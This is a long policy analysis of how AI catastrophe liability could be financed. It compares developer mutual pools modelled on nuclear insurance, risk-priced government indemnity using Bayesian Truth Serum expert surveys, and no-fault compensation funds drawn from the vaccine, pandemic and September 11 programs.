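One version of Friedman's design would avoid much of this problem by having competitors owe nothing until the responsible developer had spent everything it had. Sharing the fine in the contest reduces what the cheater pays, but under this version the responsible developer would lose as much as it would under ordinary law. Friedman calls this probably the cleanest way to limit moral hazard, but says it may not be the best rule for AI, because a failing developer might be close to a safety breakthrough or a foreign rival might buy its technology. He lists alternatives, such as making competitors pay above a fixed sum or allowing exceptions for developers worth keeping in business, but doesn't choose one. Exceptions would weaken the rule considerably, since every developer could claim to be too important to fail.

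Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers form a mutual insurer like NEIL. Members would pay premiums before any accident and get back any surplus. They could also jointly fund safety research that none would pay for alone. Their report calls its discussion of catastrophes preliminary. It has 37 authors, including one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, but states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

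The 2025 paper explains how a government might get developers to form the mutual. Congress would require each frontier developer to carry at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover and bar it from buying that cover from its own subsidiary. Commercial insurers probably would not sell that much, so developers would have to set up a mutual. If they refused, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, which would charge more.

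The two proposals give developers different reasons to watch each other. Under Friedman's, a developer pays only after a disaster, as reactor owners do under the retrospective premium. Congress created that premium in 1975, but Trout points out that owners did not police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. He concludes that a possible future bill is a weak motive. The evidence is thin, because the accident came only four years after the premium was created, and the premium was then capped at $5 million per reactor, about a thirtieth of today's maximum.

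He also says that the owners formed a mutual only after the accident, but the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* dates NEIL's forerunner to 1973. Some owners therefore had a mutual for six years without any effective peer review. Mutual ownership was evidently not enough to produce effective peer review before the owners had seen what one accident could do to all of them.

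### What a small pool would cost

The American nuclear pool consists of about $15 billion in promises from the owners of 94 operating reactors and one closed reactor that still participates. Six AI developers could promise the same total, but each would owe far more, so each default would leave a much larger gap. The table assumes that the remaining members cover any missing share. American law does not require this of reactor owners, because it limits what they can owe for each reactor.

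| For a $15 billion payment | Each of 95 reactors owes | Each of six AI developers owes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | $158 million | $2.5 billion |
| The one that caused the accident cannot pay | $160 million | $3 billion |
| One other cannot pay either | $161 million | $3.75 billion |

These sums would not ruin the largest AI companies. A developer valued at $2 trillion would owe 0.15 percent of its value if it had to pay $3 billion. Some reactor owners already face similar liability, as a company with 20 reactors would owe about $3.2 billion. A pool of $15 billion is therefore feasible, at least among rich developers.

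A much larger pool is harder to rely on, because the accident that triggers the payments could also make every member poorer. Suppose a disaster bankrupted the responsible developer and left $500 billion unpaid, so that the other five members each owed $100 billion. Each might normally be able to raise $150 billion, but if the disaster frightened investors and each could raise only $50 billion, victims would receive half of what the pool had promised. A government might also order every developer to switch off its most capable models during an investigation, which would cut off the revenue that members needed to pay.

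Reactor owners face some of the same danger. Japan shut nearly all its reactors after Fukushima, but their owners had other power stations and have kept contributing to the cost of compensation. An AI company that also sells advertising or office software might be able to keep contributing if its models were shut down, but one that sells only access to its models might not.

Members could make the pool safer by paying in advance. Six developers contributing $250 million each a year could build a $15 billion fund in ten years, before any investment income. The fund would have to avoid AI shares, which would lose value in the same disaster that led to the claims. The $2 billion policies in Trout's plan would be even easier to fund. If each member paid 6 percent of the limit a year, the low end of what insurers quoted him for smaller policies, the mutual would collect $720 million a year, enough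 to cover one full loss in less than three years.

For larger sums, Trout and colleagues would bring in other investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. But they note that these bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance coverage, and they do not expect traditional insurers to supply most of the money either.

By the same arithmetic, a modest pool would give each developer little financial reason to monitor the others. Suppose each of six developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that left its competitors with a $15 billion bill. Each competitor's share would be $3 billion, so each developer would expect to pay $15 million a year for disasters caused by the other five. An audit program that cost $10 million a year and halved everyone's risk would save each developer only $7.5 million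 a year, so none would pay for it alone, even though it would save the six of them $45 million a year in total.

This is a free-rider problem, in which each company waits for another to pay for something that benefits them all. A common inspection body would solve it, because each member's share of the program would be less than $2 million. But a developer that did not join would still benefit from the others' inspections. Reactor owners cannot easily opt out, because they need a license, which requires insurance. The AI version would therefore need a law making membership a condition of training or selling frontier models.

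### Competitors as inspectors

Utilities lose very little by sharing safety information. When INPO was founded, most American reactor owners were regional monopolies, so a company in Illinois lost no customers by telling one in Georgia how to prevent a pump failure. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. An engineer on loan from a rival could learn when the next model was due, how the developer had trained it and where it was weak.

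Large law firms also compete, and Friedman points out that many belong to mutuals that insure them against malpractice claims. This shows that rivals can share losses and agree on rules for handling them. It is weaker evidence that they would open their most valuable secrets to inspection, because an insurer can judge a law firm's procedures without learning its clients' strategies, while an AI model's risks are harder to separate from how the model works.

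The mutual could instead employ permanent inspectors who are barred for some years from joining a member company. They could run tests on the developer's own computers and send the mutual only the results. This would protect most secrets, but the inspectors would need high salaries to stay current with the technology, and the hiring bar would make them harder to recruit.

A mutual would also give developers a say in one another's conduct, because policyholders elect its board. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* presents this as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, the danger that when many well-meaning actors decide separately, the one that most underestimates a risk will go ahead. Suppose six developers each had a model that was too dangerous to release, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging such a model safe. If they decided independently, the chance that at least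 one released its model would be 26 percent. If a release needed approval from four of the six, the chance that any given model was approved would be less than 1 in 10,000.

That figure assumes independent and honest judgments, and neither is likely. Developers use similar tests and could all miss the same danger. They would also have a commercial reason to vote against a rival's safe model, or to raise its premium just before a launch. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, recommends the nuclear model for AI but accepts that industry-led governance can become a cartel or a public-relations exercise. It reports that Elon Musk has suggested peer review before the release of advanced models, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.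 Both men run companies that would benefit from slower competitors, which is a reason to look closely at who would control such a body.

American antitrust law could also stop developers from cooperating. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements, because courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would still add an explicit exemption. A 1945 federal law already exempts much of the insurance business where states regulate it, but it does not protect boycotts. If the law required insurance and a mutual owned by five developers refused to cover a sixth, the sixth could plausibly call that a boycott.

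A narrow antitrust exemption would be safer than a broad one. Developers could share test results, incident reports and security methods, but not prices or launch dates. The mutual's inspectors could recommend against a release, but a public regulator would decide whether to allow it. The regulator would receive the inspectors' findings, making it harder for members to hide a failure that embarrassed them all. Developers would lose their vote on rivals' models, but their expertise would still inform the inspections.

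### Developers outside the pool

A foreign developer could harm the pool's members without contributing to it. If a model from a company outside the United States caused a disaster, the public might turn against every AI company, just as Chernobyl damaged the reputation of reactors in countries that had never used its design. Reactor operators responded in 1989 by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges peer reviews across borders. They could include almost every operator because reactors are large, few and easy to find.

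Congress could require foreign developers to join the pool before selling to American customers. Most large companies would probably comply to keep access to the market. The rule would not affect a developer that published its model's weights abroad for free download, since it would have no sales to lose. American developers might then complain that they were paying for inspections and insurance while the developer of a free competing model paid for neither.

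Open-weight developers inside the United States could join, but other members might not want them, because a developer cannot correct a fault in copies that other people already hold. The mutual could inspect an open-weight model before publication and charge a single premium for the years of risk that follow. If the inspectors could not estimate that risk, members would have good reason to refuse cover, and if insurance were compulsory, their refusal would effectively ban the developer from publishing the model.

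## Could government sell developers indemnity priced by risk?

A pool of developers can pay only what its members can still raise after a disaster. The federal government can borrow much more, so it could sell developers an indemnity for losses that no insurer or mutual could cover, and charge more when the risk is greater. It once sold reactor owners an indemnity, but the price depended little on risk.

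The Price-Anderson Act set the basic fee at $30 a year for each megawatt of heat that a reactor could produce. At that rate, the owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of federal cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* points out that this kind of fee could reward only one precaution, choosing a less powerful reactor at the design stage. Owners paid no less if they retrained operators or replaced worn valves. Trout and colleagues report that the nuclear system has made the government a modest profit, but this shows only that there has been no large claim.

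### A fee for every training run

In place of a flat charge, Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program, which he prefers to having courts award punitive damages for near misses. It would be compulsory for any developer whose model exceeds a threshold of effective compute. This is the number of calculations in the training run, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. The program would run in a yearly cycle:

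1. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, describes possible disasters and estimates the damage from each.
2. The agency surveys experts, including the developers themselves, on how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size.
3. It combines the two estimates into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
4. A developer pays the fee for each large model it trains, and may train one only if it answered the last survey.
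5. If a disaster happens, the government pays the damages that the developer owes.

Suppose the experts give a planned model a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion one. The fee would be $150 million, with $100 million for the first disaster and $50 million for the second. If the experts later halved their estimate of the larger disaster's probability, the fee would fall to $100 million.

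The main attraction of a government seller is a lower price. Private investors would charge far more than the expected payout because they would have to commit the money in advance. A government can borrow after the disaster, so it could charge closer to the expected payout. Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026) propose a public reinsurer, or insurer of insurers, for climate disasters on similar grounds. A single $1 trillion disaster would exceed the equity of the world's reinsurers, which Collier puts at about $600 billion, according to Insurance Business' *“Re US” plan calls for government role in catastrophe reinsurance*. With a government seller, however, taxpayers would take on the uncertainty that investors charge for.

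The weak point is Trout's recommendation to make the fee a function of effective compute. His sample survey question is about "an AI trained on compute x". If every question took that form, a developer with excellent security would pay the same as a careless rival with a model of the same size. The surest way to reduce the fee would be to train a smaller model, which repeats the defect of charging by the megawatt. The program would need the individualized fees that Trout also mentions, so the survey would need questions about named developers and their safeguards.

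A fee charged once per training run can't reflect what the developer does afterward. A model can stay in use for years, and during that time the developer decides how closely to watch its customers and how well to guard the model against theft. An annual charge for as long as the model stayed in use would reward care after training as well.

### Paying experts to tell the truth

An agency can normally test forecasters by waiting to see what happens, but a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance will probably never occur, whoever is right. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It scores each answer against the other answers instead of the outcome.

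Each expert picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of the experts will pick each one. Leaving out a small adjustment for extreme values, the rule that Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, set out is:

score = ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here k is the expert's own answer, xⱼ is the share of experts who chose answer j, pⱼ is the share this expert predicted, and yₖ is the geometric mean of all the experts' predictions for answer k. The first part, the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than the experts predicted. The second part, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

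Suppose an agency asks 100 experts whether a planned model's risk is high or low. Forty answer "high" and predict that 30 percent of the group will answer "high". The other 60 answer "low" and predict that 15 percent will answer "high". The geometric means of all 100 predictions are 19.8 percent for "high" and 78.6 percent for "low".

| | Answered "high" | Answered "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | ln(0.400 / 0.198) = 0.70 | ln(0.600 / 0.786) = −0.27 |
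| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Total | 0.68 | −0.45 |

At $10,000 a point, each expert who answered "high" would gain about $6,800 and each who answered "low" would lose about $4,500. The gains and losses cancel out across the panel, so the agency would probably have to add a flat payment to get experts to take part.

The rule works because people tend to expect more agreement with their own view than others expect. An expert who privately thinks the risk is low expects 85 percent of the panel to answer "low". If she is right, "low" will earn an information score of 0.03 and "high" will earn −0.10. An expert who thinks the risk is high expects 30 percent to answer "high", in which case "high" would earn 0.49 and "low" −0.14. Both expect to score best by answering honestly, provided the others are honest too. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation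 Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) explains more generally that an honest answer carries information about what other people will say, and that distorting the answer can only lose some of it.

### Where the survey could fail

Developers have a reason to lie about their risk. Suppose the agency averages the estimates of 100 experts and arrives at a fee of $150 million. A developer that reported no risk, instead of the average, would cut its fee by $1.5 million. That saving is more than a hundred times the gap between the winning and losing scores in the example. If six developers sat on a panel of 20 and all reported no risk, each would save $45 million.

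Trout offers two ways to discourage developers from understating the danger to lower their own fees. The agency could raise the survey payments until developers earned more by answering honestly than by lying, or it could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The second is cheaper, but developers could still lie to raise their rivals' fees. Trout considers this a strength because it would tempt developers who had agreed to understate the danger to break the agreement. But exaggerating the danger to hurt a competitor is also dishonest. Using the median answer instead of the average would limit the effect of both kinds of lie.

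He would also fill most of the panel with independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. The fines matter because the scoring rule does not penalize collusion by the whole panel. If every member agreed to answer "low", their scores would add up to zero, as they do when everyone is honest.

Finding enough independent experts may be difficult. The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes a group so large that one answer barely changes the totals, which Carvalho and Larson call by far their most stringent assumption. People who understand both frontier models and, say, power grids are scarce, and many of them work for developers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a case with three respondents in which honesty is not the best strategy. It also notes that the penalty is infinite if someone predicts that nobody will choose an answer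 and somebody does. Carvalho and Larson avoid this by moving extreme predictions slightly away from zero and one.

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for small groups in 2012, and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes how it works for questions with two answers. The agency picks two other experts at random. It takes the first one's prediction of how many people will answer "high", and moves it up if the expert being scored answered "high" or down if she answered "low". It then scores the adjusted prediction, p, against the second expert's answer. The score is 2p − p² if that answer is "high" and −p² if it is "low". (She earns a separate score for her own prediction.)

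Suppose the first expert predicted 20 percent and the adjustment is 10 points. Answering "high" produces a prediction of 30 percent, and answering "low" produces 10 percent. If q is the chance that the second expert said "high", the expected score is 0.6q − 0.09 for answering "high" and 0.2q − 0.01 for answering "low". These are equal when q is 20 percent. Even without a large crowd, the expert should therefore answer "high" only if she thinks "high" answers are more common than the first expert predicted.

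Neither version corrects an error that everyone shares. If all the experts rely on the same flawed safety test, they can report the same wrong number in good faith, and the fee will be too low. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy*, Prelec himself identified two conditions that weaken the incentive to be honest. Both are likely here. One is public knowledge of how people will answer. If everyone correctly predicts that 40 percent will say "high", both answers earn an information score of zero. Trout would ban participants from polling experts just before the survey, but they could still infer from the fee scale roughly what the panel had said the year before.

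The other condition is that people give the same answer for different reasons. One expert may say "high" because she fears biological weapons and another because he expects a thief to steal the model, so neither answer is much evidence about the other. The agency could reduce this problem by asking about each disaster separately.

Trout says the available studies agree with the theory but that more are needed. The truth serum study he cites appeared in a marketing journal in 2013, and it did not test respondents whose answers affected fees as large as $150 million. The survey is more promising for getting developers to share what they know than for finding the true odds. A developer could reveal that it was worried about a model without revealing the secret information behind that worry.

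### Spending the fees on research

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which has the same free-rider problem as joint inspections. To choose the projects, he would use quadratic funding, a matching scheme that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. If each contributor i gives a project cᵢ, the project receives a total of:

(Σ√cᵢ)²

The government pays the difference between a project's total funding and the private contributions. If six developers each give $1 million, the square roots of their contributions add up to 6,000, and the project receives the square of that sum, $36 million, of which the government pays $30 million. If one developer gives $6 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula is based on the idea that support from many contributors is a sign that the research is useful to the whole industry.

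Fraud would therefore be profitable. A developer that gave $1 million through four subsidiaries, $250,000 each, would turn it into $4 million. Splitting the same $1 million among 100 subsidiaries would turn it into $100 million. An agency could detect this fairly easily if there were only six developers and it knew their corporate structures. Collusion among real companies would be harder to stop. Six developers could each propose a project and give $1 million to all six projects. Each developer would spend $6 million, and its own project would receive $36 million. Trout acknowledges that the scheme needs defenses against both fraud and collusion. The government could also limit what any project receives.

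Shared error is a problem here too, because if no developer takes a danger seriously, none will contribute money to address it and the government will have nothing to match. Developers would also have little reason to support research that might show their best-selling models to be unsafe. The government should probably keep part of the money for projects it chooses itself.

Money spent on research is also not available for victims. After a disaster, the government would have to pay the whole indemnity from new taxes or borrowing.

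### Putting private money in front

Other proposals use private money before public money. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) draws on nuclear, terrorism, crop, flood and medical malpractice insurance to design a three-layer scheme for frontier AI. Trout and colleagues sketch a "coverage tower" in their 2026 report, and CSIS's staged backstop also has three layers.

| Proposal | Pays first | Pays second | Pays last |
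|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers | A mutual owned by developers, perhaps with catastrophe bonds | The government |
| CSIS | Private cover for each developer | A pool funded by the industry | The government |
| Stetler | Compulsory private insurance for each developer | An industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses | The government, as reinsurer |

The second layer differs more than the table's headings suggest. Unlike the nuclear pool, Stetler's pool would pay for routine losses and leave extreme ones to federal reinsurance. Developers would therefore have less of their own money at stake in a catastrophe, and so less reason to watch one another.

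Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also builds on Price-Anderson, adding a pricing model and public oversight. Her examples include risk-management tools in health care and self-driving cars. Public money seems harder to justify for these uses, because accidents involving one patient or one car are small enough for private insurers to cover and will soon be common enough for them to price.

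Trout and colleagues describe the proportions of their AI insurance tower as illustrative and give no dollar amounts for its layers. CSIS misreads their report as sketching an AI system with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The $500 million is the report's figure for the first layer of nuclear insurance, and it puts the nuclear industry's pool at about $13 billion. The "low tens of billions" is its estimate of the largest catastrophe that private markets as a whole could absorb. A legislator who relied on CSIS would wrongly think that 37 insurance and AI specialists had recommended a pool of a particular size.

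CSIS argues that if fears about insurability prove exaggerated, its backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. This overlooks Heyes's point about reactors, that a promise to pay has value even in years without an accident, and taxpayers bear the cost of that promise if developers don't. CSIS's recommendation sets no price for the federal layer. Trout and colleagues say the government could ask for premium contributions in return for its coverage. They also suggest that it share summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which would help insurers price the layers below.

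Any of these designs could include a risk-based fee. Private insurers and the pool would pay for smaller catastrophes, and the government would charge only for covering losses beyond what they pay.

### Do governments keep charging the right price?

The US government has never charged insurers in advance for sharing their terrorism losses. After a certified attack, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. If the whole industry's losses are below a set threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance, as Carpenter and colleagues explain. Because the surcharge comes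 after the attack, it can't reward a building owner for installing barriers beforehand.

Trout and colleagues call the program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Carpenter and colleagues are more favorable, citing government reviews that found it had strengthened the private market. Both may be right, since cheap federal cover would encourage insurers to sell more policies whether or not it made buildings safer.

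Congress has at least reduced the subsidy since 2003, when insurers' deductible was 7 percent of premiums and the federal government covered 90 percent of losses above it. But Congress created the terrorism insurance program in 2002 as a three-year measure, has renewed it four times, and has never added an upfront charge. Trout wants his own program to expire unless Congress renews it, and cites terrorism insurance and Price-Anderson as precedents. Neither is encouraging, because Congress has repeatedly extended both, and Price-Anderson now runs to 2065.

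The terrorism program has a useful method for estimating damage. For 2026, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate losses if terrorists exploded a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disabled a large cloud provider. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, by one estimate, and the program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The AI version that Carpenter and colleagues propose could supply the damage estimates for Trout's fee. But insurers in these exercises don't estimate how likely an attack is, so the agency would still need a survey or another source for the probabilities.

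Flood insurance offers a more direct test because the government does charge for it. The National Flood Insurance Program has sold policies to homeowners since 1968, and for decades it charged many older houses less than their risk justified. Congress voted in 2012 to phase out many of these discounts, but homeowners protested, and in 2014 Congress reversed or slowed many of the increases. In 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion that the program owed the Treasury. Since 2021 the program has calculated a price for each house based on its own risk, but the law limits most increases to 18 percent a year. At that limit, a $1,000 premium takes nine years to reach a risk-based price of $4,000.

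A limit like that on fee increases would do more harm in AI, where risk could grow faster. If the estimated risk of the largest models doubled every year and fees could rise by only 18 percent a year, developers would be paying about 7 percent of the correct price after five years.

Trout's fee might be easier to keep high than flood premiums, because only a few companies would pay it, while millions of homeowners can vote against a higher premium. But those companies can afford good lobbyists, and they could argue that a high fee would help foreign competitors. The new climate proposal aims to preserve accurate prices and avoid open-ended subsidies, according to NRDC's *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help*. The flood program shows that a government can know the right price for a risk and still not charge it. Congress could write the formula into law so that fees followed the survey automatically.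 Legislators could still repeal the formula, but only by an open vote.

### Losses that no government survives

An indemnity is worthless if the party that promised it no longer exists. Trout acknowledges that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against existential risks. The Treasury could pay victims of a $500 billion disaster, but nobody could pay after one that destroyed the state or killed everyone, and there might be no survivors to compensate.

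For those risks, the fee would be what economists call a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity is expected to impose on other people. Trout accepts this description of his program. A tax can still make a developer more careful, because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. But the developer would get no protection in return, so it would have a strong reason to fight the charge.

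The fee would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. The Congressional Budget Office used a value of $5 million per death for reactor accidents. At that value, the deaths of about 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $41 quadrillion. If experts estimated that a new model had a one in a billion chance of causing human extinction, the fee would be $41 million, which a large developer could easily pay. At one in a million, it would be $41 billion, and few developers would train the model.

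## Would a no-fault compensation fund work better?

A no-fault compensation fund pays injured people without proof that anyone was careless, whereas the schemes described so far start with one company's liability and then find someone to pay it. Claimants must show that the fund covers their injury, and in return the law largely shields the producer from lawsuits. Unlike a company held strictly liable, a fund can pay even when the producer is bankrupt, because its money comes from a tax on the whole industry or from the public. The United States has tried this approach for vaccines, emergency medicines and the September 11 attacks, with very different results.

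### Vaccines

In the late 1970s and 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove some manufacturers out of the market and led others to raise prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). Vaccine makers had better evidence that they needed protection than reactor makers had offered, because some had already left the market. In 1986 Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, funded by a 75-cent tax on each dose.

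An injured person files a petition against the health secretary instead of the manufacturer, and one of eight court officers called special masters decides it. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If an injury matches the table, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the petitioner must supply a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains. The program pays $250,000 for a death, the same as in 1986.

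By August 2026 the program had received about 30,100 petitions and found 13,310 eligible for payment, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that runs it. It had paid about $5.0 billion to injured people and $650 million to lawyers, who cannot charge clients anything extra. A case takes two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 were pending in September 2025.

Petitioners succeed more often than they used to. KFF calculates that 28 percent of decided petitions won compensation in the ten fiscal years to 2015, and 77 percent in the next ten. One reason is that the government added shoulder injuries from vaccination to the table in 2017. The earlier figure is also unusually low because thousands of petitions blaming vaccines for autism failed in 2011 and 2012, after the special masters found no credible evidence of a link.

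Petitioners can sue if they reject an award, or if they withdraw after 240 days without a decision, but the law allows them few kinds of claim. Hannah Bruesewitz developed seizures as a baby after a 1992 vaccination. The government removed her seizure disorder from the program's injury table a month before her parents filed their petition, and a special master denied the petition. Her parents then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the 1986 law bars all claims over a vaccine's design. Manufacturers can still face claims over a faulty batch or an inadequate warning.

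The program's list of injuries has become a political target. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, promised in July 2025 to overhaul the program. By early 2026 he had removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on it, according to *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program*, an article in the vaccine-critical newsletter tdefender that cites STAT. In October he began a department-wide effort to document reported injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

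Kennedy has also argued for compensating autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough to pay $250,000 each to about 18,600 people. Far more American children have an autism diagnosis, so adding autism to the table could bankrupt the program.

One bill would expand the program by moving COVID-19 vaccine claims into it, raising the cap on damages and requiring at least ten special masters, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026). The bill would also raise the tax to $2.20 a dose, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. Another bill would instead let people sue without using the program first, according to Congress.wiki's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act*.

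### Pandemic countermeasures

A 2005 law gives much broader immunity to companies that supply vaccines, drugs and other products in a declared health emergency. People hurt by these products apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which depends on annual appropriations. Government staff decide the claims without a hearing, no court reviews the result, and applicants pay their own lawyers.

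By June 2026 the program had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004. It had found 149 eligible and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). At an earlier count, it had made 81 payments totaling just over $13 million, about three quarters of them under $10,000.

About 73 percent of the denials were for missing the one-year deadline or failing to supply medical records, rather than on medical grounds. Staff decided roughly 1,800 claims on the evidence, and about 8 percent of those succeeded. By comparison, about 85 percent of the vaccine petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025 won compensation (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*).

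Some of that gap may exist because the product caused fewer of the claimed injuries. But the pandemic program also requires stronger proof, and it has had no injury table for COVID-19 products. The government planned to propose one in November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. A woman whose claim had failed sued in May to force it to propose one.

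### September 11

Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks, when lawsuits threatened to bankrupt the airlines. The same law limited each airline's liability to its insurance, about $1.5 billion per plane. Families could sue within that limit, or give up the right to sue and apply to the fund. About 97 percent of the families of those killed chose the fund. It paid $7.049 billion in public money to 5,560 claimants before it closed (Szymendera 2024, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*).

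Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for people who had become ill from the dust and debris, this time with a spending limit of $2.775 billion. It raised the limit to $7.375 billion in 2015, but that was still too little. In February 2019 the fund announced that it would cut awards by 50 to 70 percent, and Congress removed the limit five months later. By the end of 2025 the reopened fund had awarded $16.88 billion to more than 71,000 people and was receiving about 900 new claims a month, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

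Like the vaccine program, the reopened fund relies on a list of illnesses, including more than 60 types of cancer. It uses hours of exposure to decide who probably became ill from the dust. A rescuer who worked at the site in the first four days needs at least 4 hours there, while someone who only passed through lower Manhattan, outside the dust cloud, needs 20.

| | Vaccines | Pandemic countermeasures | September 11 |
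|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | 75 cents a dose | Annual appropriations | Open-ended public money, except from 2011 to 2019 |
| List of covered injuries | Yes | None for COVID-19 products | Yes, for later illnesses |
| Claims paid | About 13,300 | 90 | More than 76,000 |
| Paid to victims | About $5.0 billion | Just over $13 million for the first 81 | About $23.9 billion |
| Right to sue instead | Yes, but not over design | Almost none | Yes, up to the airlines' insurance |

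### Which AI harms could go on a list?

A list of covered injuries works when the injury is rare without the exposure. If an exposure raises the share of people with a condition from b to b + e, it caused e / (b + e) of the cases. A severe allergic reaction in the four hours after a vaccination almost never has another cause, so that fraction is close to one. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot raised the rate of depression from 8 percent to 9 percent. The chatbot would then have caused one in nine cases of depression among heavy users. A fund that listed depression would pay for all nine because it couldn't tell which one the chatbot had caused.

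| Harm | Could a fund list it? | What a claimant would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income from an attributed cyberattack | Yes | An affected system and income records for a fixed period |
| Infection with an engineered pathogen | Yes | A test result that matches the identified strain |
| Injury in a blackout that an AI agent caused | For some injuries | Being in the area, with a listed injury such as carbon monoxide poisoning |
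| Depression after long chatbot use | No | The condition is common and has many causes |
| Loss of a job to automation | No | Employers cut jobs for several reasons at once |
| A false statement about a person | No | Someone must judge the statement and the damage case by case |

For harms that could go on a list, investigators would have to establish only once that an AI system had played a substantial part in the event. Each victim would then need to show only that the event had affected them. The fund could pay without anyone identifying the model's developer, just as applicants to the pandemic program don't have to name the manufacturer. This is an advantage over developer liability, under which victims might wait months to learn which company to sue.

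A fund for AI harms would also treat similar victims differently. A hospital that criminals shut down would receive compensation only if they had used an AI agent. The September 11 fund had the same flaw, because victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had no comparable program. Congress accepted that difference because September 11 was exceptional, but the same difference would be harder to justify for cyberattacks that happen every month. Even for harms that are easy to list, the fund should probably pay only after large events.

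### What should the tax fall on?

A per-dose tax raises more money as more people face the risk, but it doesn't closely match the risk of each vaccine. Influenza vaccines made up 48 percent of the covered doses distributed from 2006 to 2024, but 75 percent of the successful petitions filed in those years. Since every dose is taxed at the same rate, taxes on other vaccines help pay for influenza claims.

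An AI fund could tax developers on their revenue, usage or computing. Suppose it needed $3 billion a year from developers that together earned $100 billion, answered 3 trillion requests and spent $150 billion on computing. It could raise that by charging 3 percent of revenue, a tenth of a cent per request or 2 percent of computing costs.

A tax on usage would be most like a tax on vaccine doses, but requests to an AI differ far more in danger than doses do. Millions of people asking for recipes pose less risk than one person getting help with a pathogen. Developers could also reduce the tax by combining many small requests into one large one. Revenue is easier to audit, though a company that sells AI as part of its office software would have to decide how much of the price to count. Neither tax would raise money from a model that the developer gave away or had not yet released, such as some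 of those that broke into Hugging Face.

A tax on computing would cover unreleased models and models that developers give away. But it would also tax safety tests, and it would raise less money as developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing. It seems best to combine a charge on large training runs with a percentage of revenue while a model is on sale. Safety testing could be exempt. Even this combination would only determine who pays into the fund. To reward careful developers, the rates would have to depend on inspections, which the vaccine tax's rates never have.

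### A disaster larger than the fund

The vaccine trust fund has built its reserve over almost four decades. In fiscal 2025 it collected $131 million in tax and spent $314 million, and interest on the reserve covered much of the difference. Administrators can plan for this spending because vaccine injuries occur at a fairly steady rate. An AI fund might receive few claims for ten years and then tens of thousands in a week.

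Suppose the fund held $10 billion when an engineered pathogen killed 50,000 people. At the vaccine program's $250,000 per death, it would owe $12.5 billion and could pay 80 cents on the dollar. At about $1.27 million, the average award from the original September 11 fund, it would owe $63.5 billion and could pay 16 cents. Survivors' claims would reduce both payouts. If the fund paid claims in full in the order it decided them, it would run out of money before paying later families, so it would need a rule like the one in nuclear law that limits early payments.

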